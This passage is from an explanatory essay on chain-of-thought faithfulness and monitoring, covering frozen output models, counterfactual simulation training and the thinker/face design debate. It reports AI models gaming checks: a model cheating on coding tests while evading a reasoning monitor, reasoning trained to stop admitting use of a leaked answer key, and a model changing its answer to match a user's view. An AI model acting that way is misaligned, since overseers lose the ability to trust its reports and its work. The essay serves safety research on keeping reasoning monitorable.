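| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 11.2 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 5.3 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
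| MMLU (academic subjects) | 4.4 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | −1.5 | −1.6 | 0.1 |

On the science questions, cutting the beginning of the reasoning did far more relative harm than cutting the end. We would expect this if the answer choice came early in the reasoning and the justification followed, though Viteri and colleagues don't report whether it did. On GSM8K the end mattered more, which is consistent with reasoning that finishes with a result.

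Addition is the exception, since the model that could see the question lost 1.5 points more accuracy. Both models got about 98% of the sums right with intact reasoning, and replacing a fifth of its characters made each model get roughly half of those sums wrong. So both already depended heavily on the reasoning, and hiding the question did not increase that dependence. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the contradiction between the intact question and the garbled reasoning may have confused the model that saw both. The difference could also be chance.

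More dependence on the reasoning isn't always better. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* gives the example of a person whom an experimenter forces to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and who then has to name the main language of Paris. The correct answer, "French," contradicts what the person was forced to say. An $F$ that receives the question and ignores a bad argument would also look insensitive to the reasoning, even though it was doing its job well.

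For the same reason, stronger output models will likely depend less on the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that larger models' answers were less sensitive to changes in their reasoning, and suggested that this is because larger models can often predict the answer without it. A trainer who wants a strong $F$ to rely on the reasoning will probably have to hide the question from it.

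### Giving the reasoning to other models

If the reasoning generator and the output model had developed a private language, other models shouldn't be able to use it. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K reasoning to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 throughout training. As Llama's reward rose, the reasoning also became more useful to the other three models. The same happened on Wikipedia text when Llama scored reasoning written by Mistral.

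GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Viteri and colleagues argue that it couldn't decode anything sophisticated, so the reasoning must be in ordinary language. This is fair evidence against a code that only Llama can read. But GPT-2 can copy "108" as well as any other model, so transfer doesn't rule out answer leakage. Nor does transfer rule out a hidden message alongside a readable one, since the readable part alone could be enough to help the other models. Reasoning that helps other models also may not be readable to people, and Viteri and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

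They say that their method makes reasoning sufficient but doesn't guarantee that it mirrors the model's internal computation. They think the KL penalty and the length limit make invented explanations unlikely in practice. That seems too hopeful, because a KL penalty favours text that the starting model would plausibly have written, and that includes tidy explanations for answers the model already knows.

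An appendix sketches a version in which the reader is a person. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show. Training it on cases that people have labelled might teach it to report what a labeller would believe, even after a thief has tampered with the camera. Viteri and colleagues propose rewarding messages that help a person predict the camera's future images, which requires no access to the AI's internals. But they acknowledge that this favours reporting what the labeller would believe. If the thief leaves a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, a message can help the person predict the images perfectly without mentioning the theft.

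### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

In Counterfactual Simulation Training (Hase and Potts), a simulator whose weights are fixed, like $F$'s, uses the model's reasoning and answer to predict how the model would answer an altered version of the question. This gets closer to faithfulness than having the simulator solve the original problem.

In most of the experiments, Hase and Potts add a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", to a two-option question. The altered version is the same question without the cue. On MMLU questions, the cues used in training changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, 35% of the time. If the reasoning shows that the professor's opinion determined the answer, the simulator can infer that the answer would have been different without the cue. Without any mention of the professor, the simulator will probably guess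 wrong.

When reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to say openly that the cue mattered, trying up to ten times to produce a version that passes. Training then makes the passing reasoning more probable and the failing reasoning less probable. The simulator also predicts from the answer alone, which shows how much the reasoning adds. Training weights examples differently depending on whether the reasoning helps or misleads.

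On a set of logic questions, training raised the share of cases in which the simulator caught a cue that had changed the answer from 12% to 87%. It raised false alarms less than 3% of the time. This matters because a model could otherwise pass by attributing every answer to the cue. The improvement also extended to cues not included in training.

The trained model still gives way to the cues, but it now admits doing so. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The untrained model notes her opinion but answers "no" on the grounds that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. The trained model reasons that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", then says it will adjust its response to match her view, and answers "no".

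The trained reasoning first reaches the answer the model would have given without the cue, then changes it in the text. The explanation may be accurate partly because the text now carries out the step it describes. An explanation that is accurate for this reason is just as useful to someone monitoring the model, but it isn't evidence that the model can inspect its hidden workings.

Direct rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning against the same test. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten, and it generalised better to new cues (81% versus about 67%). The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers caught and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly left alone. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed its length.

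The gains were much smaller for general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points on the logic questions. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning, and there was no improvement on MMLU. The gains were also small for cues that argued against an answer. Qwen3-235B's combined score rose from 53% to 57% with these cues, compared with 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts trained separately on cues and general changes and found no transfer between the two.

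In their experiments, one model writes both the reasoning and the answer. With a separate $F$, the simulator would have to predict what the generator and $F$ do together, and an admission in the reasoning could change $F$'s answer. After reading "The answer is yes, but the user disagrees, so no", $F$ might well answer "yes".

### The case for separate thinking and speaking models

In 2022, before today's reasoning models, AI safety researcher Tamera Lanham proposed supervising language models by making them think out loud and checking the text for plans that people would reject, such as deceiving them or seeking power. She said this would require tests of whether the reasoning is authentic, ways to build models that pass those tests, and tools to oversee what those models write.

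Two of her suggestions for building such models apply to a generator that already has the answer. One was to use a network with fewer layers, which can compute less before it writes anything. The other was to train a second network to extract the answer from the model's internal state partway through its reasoning, and then train the model to make that extraction fail. A separate output model does neither, because it only restricts what happens after the reasoning is written.

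Lanham thought developers could use the oversight to block an action when the reasoning behind it looks bad, or to fine-tune the model towards reasoning that people approve of. She warned that such fine-tuning could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Critics added that training on correct conclusions would also pull the text away from ordinary language, and that a KL penalty would preserve only the look of human reasoning. Another objection was that a dangerous plan needn't contain a bad thought, since an AI might do great damage as a side effect of a project without ever considering the people affected. The overseer would then have to foresee the damage alone. Lanham replied that her proposal targeted reasoning that people would disapprove of and that other dangers would remain.

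Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later proposed splitting the work between two models. The "shoggoth", named after a shapeless monster in horror fiction, does the thinking, and the "face" turns the result into what the user sees. A paraphraser between them rewrites the reasoning. Developers train the face to be polite and agreeable, but don't train the reasoning to look good. The hope is that any plan to mislead someone will appear in the reasoning, where a developer can read it.

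Demski objected that the untouched reasoning is like a canary in a coal mine. It might warn a developer about deception, but the warning is useful only if the developer is willing to discard the model. He doubted that companies would do so, given the money at stake. He also objected that a developer who has promised not to train on the reasoning can't use deception found there as a training signal to remove it. And he thought deceptive habits are hard to remove once a model has them, so developers should stay well away from them throughout training.

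A correspondent suggested going further and deliberately training the face to be more deceptive. Demski replied that this would destroy a warning sign before it was needed. The correspondent answered that only the face would receive this training, and that as a separate model it wouldn't pass its habits on to the thinker. Demski admitted that he had missed this distinction, but said that a thinker trained alongside a deceptive face still learns thoughts that help the face deceive. He worried that if the developer later discarded the face and trained the thinker for honesty, some of that skill might survive undetected.

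Another reply was that the face could be a fairly weak model, perhaps no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it couldn't scheme cleverly on its own. Demski answered that the face and the reasoning together could still form a clever schemer. He still thought that a lie detector that works only some of the time is better than none, and he called the design a great science experiment, though not a safety method for deployment. One use he suggested was to filter the system's outputs for honesty and train a new model, from the same base, on only the honest ones. He later directed readers to an updated version of his views, written after a discussion with Kokotajlo.

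A design in which a trained planner writes for a frozen reader came out of the same debate. It is closer to a fixed $F$ than Kokotajlo's design, which trains the face. This difference matters a great deal for honesty.

### Where pressure on appearance lands

Suppose a rater scores each output $S(y)$ for how good it looks. If $F$ is fixed, policy-gradient training on that score changes only how $G$ writes the reasoning, even though the rater never sees the reasoning. If a certain kind of reasoning tends to lower the score of $F$'s output, training will make that reasoning rarer. This is a deduction from the update rule, not an experimental finding.

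An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. A generator sometimes finds the answers to its problems in a leaked answer key, and half of its reasoning samples admit this. When the reasoning contains the admission, $F$ repeats it in its output 80% of the time. The rater gives 0.5 to an output with the admission and 0.9 to one without. Candid reasoning therefore earns

0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.58

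on average, and silent reasoning earns 0.90. After ten rounds in which each sample's share grows in proportion to its reward, only about 1% of the reasoning would still mention the answer key. The generator would be using it as much as before.

Kokotajlo's design sends the pressure somewhere else. If $\phi$ stands for the face's weights, the score for appearance changes only those:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[S(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[S(y)\,\nabla_\phi\log F_\phi(y\mid x,z)\big].$$

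The face can learn to leave out the admission even when the reasoning contains it. The output then becomes less honest, but training doesn't push the reasoning to change. This holds only if the developer keeps the appearance score out of the thinker's reward altogether. Otherwise, candid reasoning would lose reward until the face learned to leave the admission out.

A trainer who can't update $F$ can instruct it never to repeat admissions, which is a partial substitute. If that lowers the rate from 80% to 5%, candid reasoning earns 0.88 and makes up 44% of the samples after ten rounds instead of 1%. The pressure against candor is weaker but remains, and after 50 rounds the share would be about a quarter. As in Kokotajlo's design, the drawback is that the output conceals something from users, and only a person who reads the reasoning will find out.

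None of this applies when the reward doesn't depend on appearance. If a program checks whether $F$ answered £12, a candid sample and a silent one earn the same reward on average if $F$ is equally likely to be right after either. So a fixed $F$ is much better suited to problems with checkable answers than to outputs that people or models rate.

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and directly penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as suspicious. The model learned to cheat without alerting the monitor. In one sample discussed under Kokotajlo's post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, most of the reasoning looks like a real attempt to find a bug. The model decides to cheat in a few words at the end, where it considers having the "test adapted to behavior". One commenter first took the strange text for a full hidden code, but withdrew the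 claim after rereading it.

That penalty acted on the reasoning itself. With a fixed $F$ and a rater who sees only outputs, training would put pressure on the reasoning only where it affects $F$'s output. A plan to cheat that never changes how the output looks wouldn't lower the generator's reward, so it could remain readable in the reasoning.

Another commenter suggested giving a model private reasoning before each step of a task and showing the grader only the finished step. This repeats the division between thinker and face at every step. But if the same weights produce both parts, training the visible steps may also change the private reasoning.

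### Will developers keep reasoning readable?

Even without any pressure on how it looks, reasoning can become harder to read because shorter text takes less computation. OpenAI's model often dropped words such as "the" and "is". Some commenters saw this as a first step towards an unreadable shorthand, while another replied that models without such training also drop words. Kokotajlo's side expects that much more reinforcement learning will eventually produce an alien language, or that developers will let models think in internal numbers instead of words. Companies would then have to give up readable reasoning, keep it and fall behind their competitors, or all agree to keep it.

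A fixed output model should slow this drift, because an invented shorthand earns reward only if $F$ can already follow it. But a language model reads text without articles well, and it may be able to follow notes much more compressed than a person could.

However, there may be a commercial reason to keep reasoning readable. In the same discussion, nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous writer of the essay on unfaithfulness, says that OpenAI's o3-mini, which hid its reasoning, kept failing at one part of a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its reasoning, so he could immediately see that it needed more room to work through that part. He gave it that room and switched to it for the task. If many customers behave like this, readable reasoning is a selling point, though another commenter wondered whether such users might be only 1% of the total.

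In a 2025 joint paper on monitorability, Korbak and colleagues from several leading AI companies and research groups asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect their ability to monitor reasoning. OpenAI had already recommended against training reasoning to look good when it published the coding experiment. In September 2026 it said that its graders do not see the reasoning and that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Hiding the reasoning from graders therefore didn't prevent a decline, though the cause isn't clear from this alone.

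Such a rule can also fail indirectly. A programming mistake could pass the full transcript to a grader. A new model could start its training on reasoning from an older model whose reasoning had been graded, and inherit its habits. In a single model, training on the output can also change the reasoning because the two share weights. Using separate models prevents this spillover. But a developer who trains a generator against a fixed $F$ and a rater could follow the rule, never showing the reasoning to any grader, and still apply all of the rater's pressure to the reasoning.
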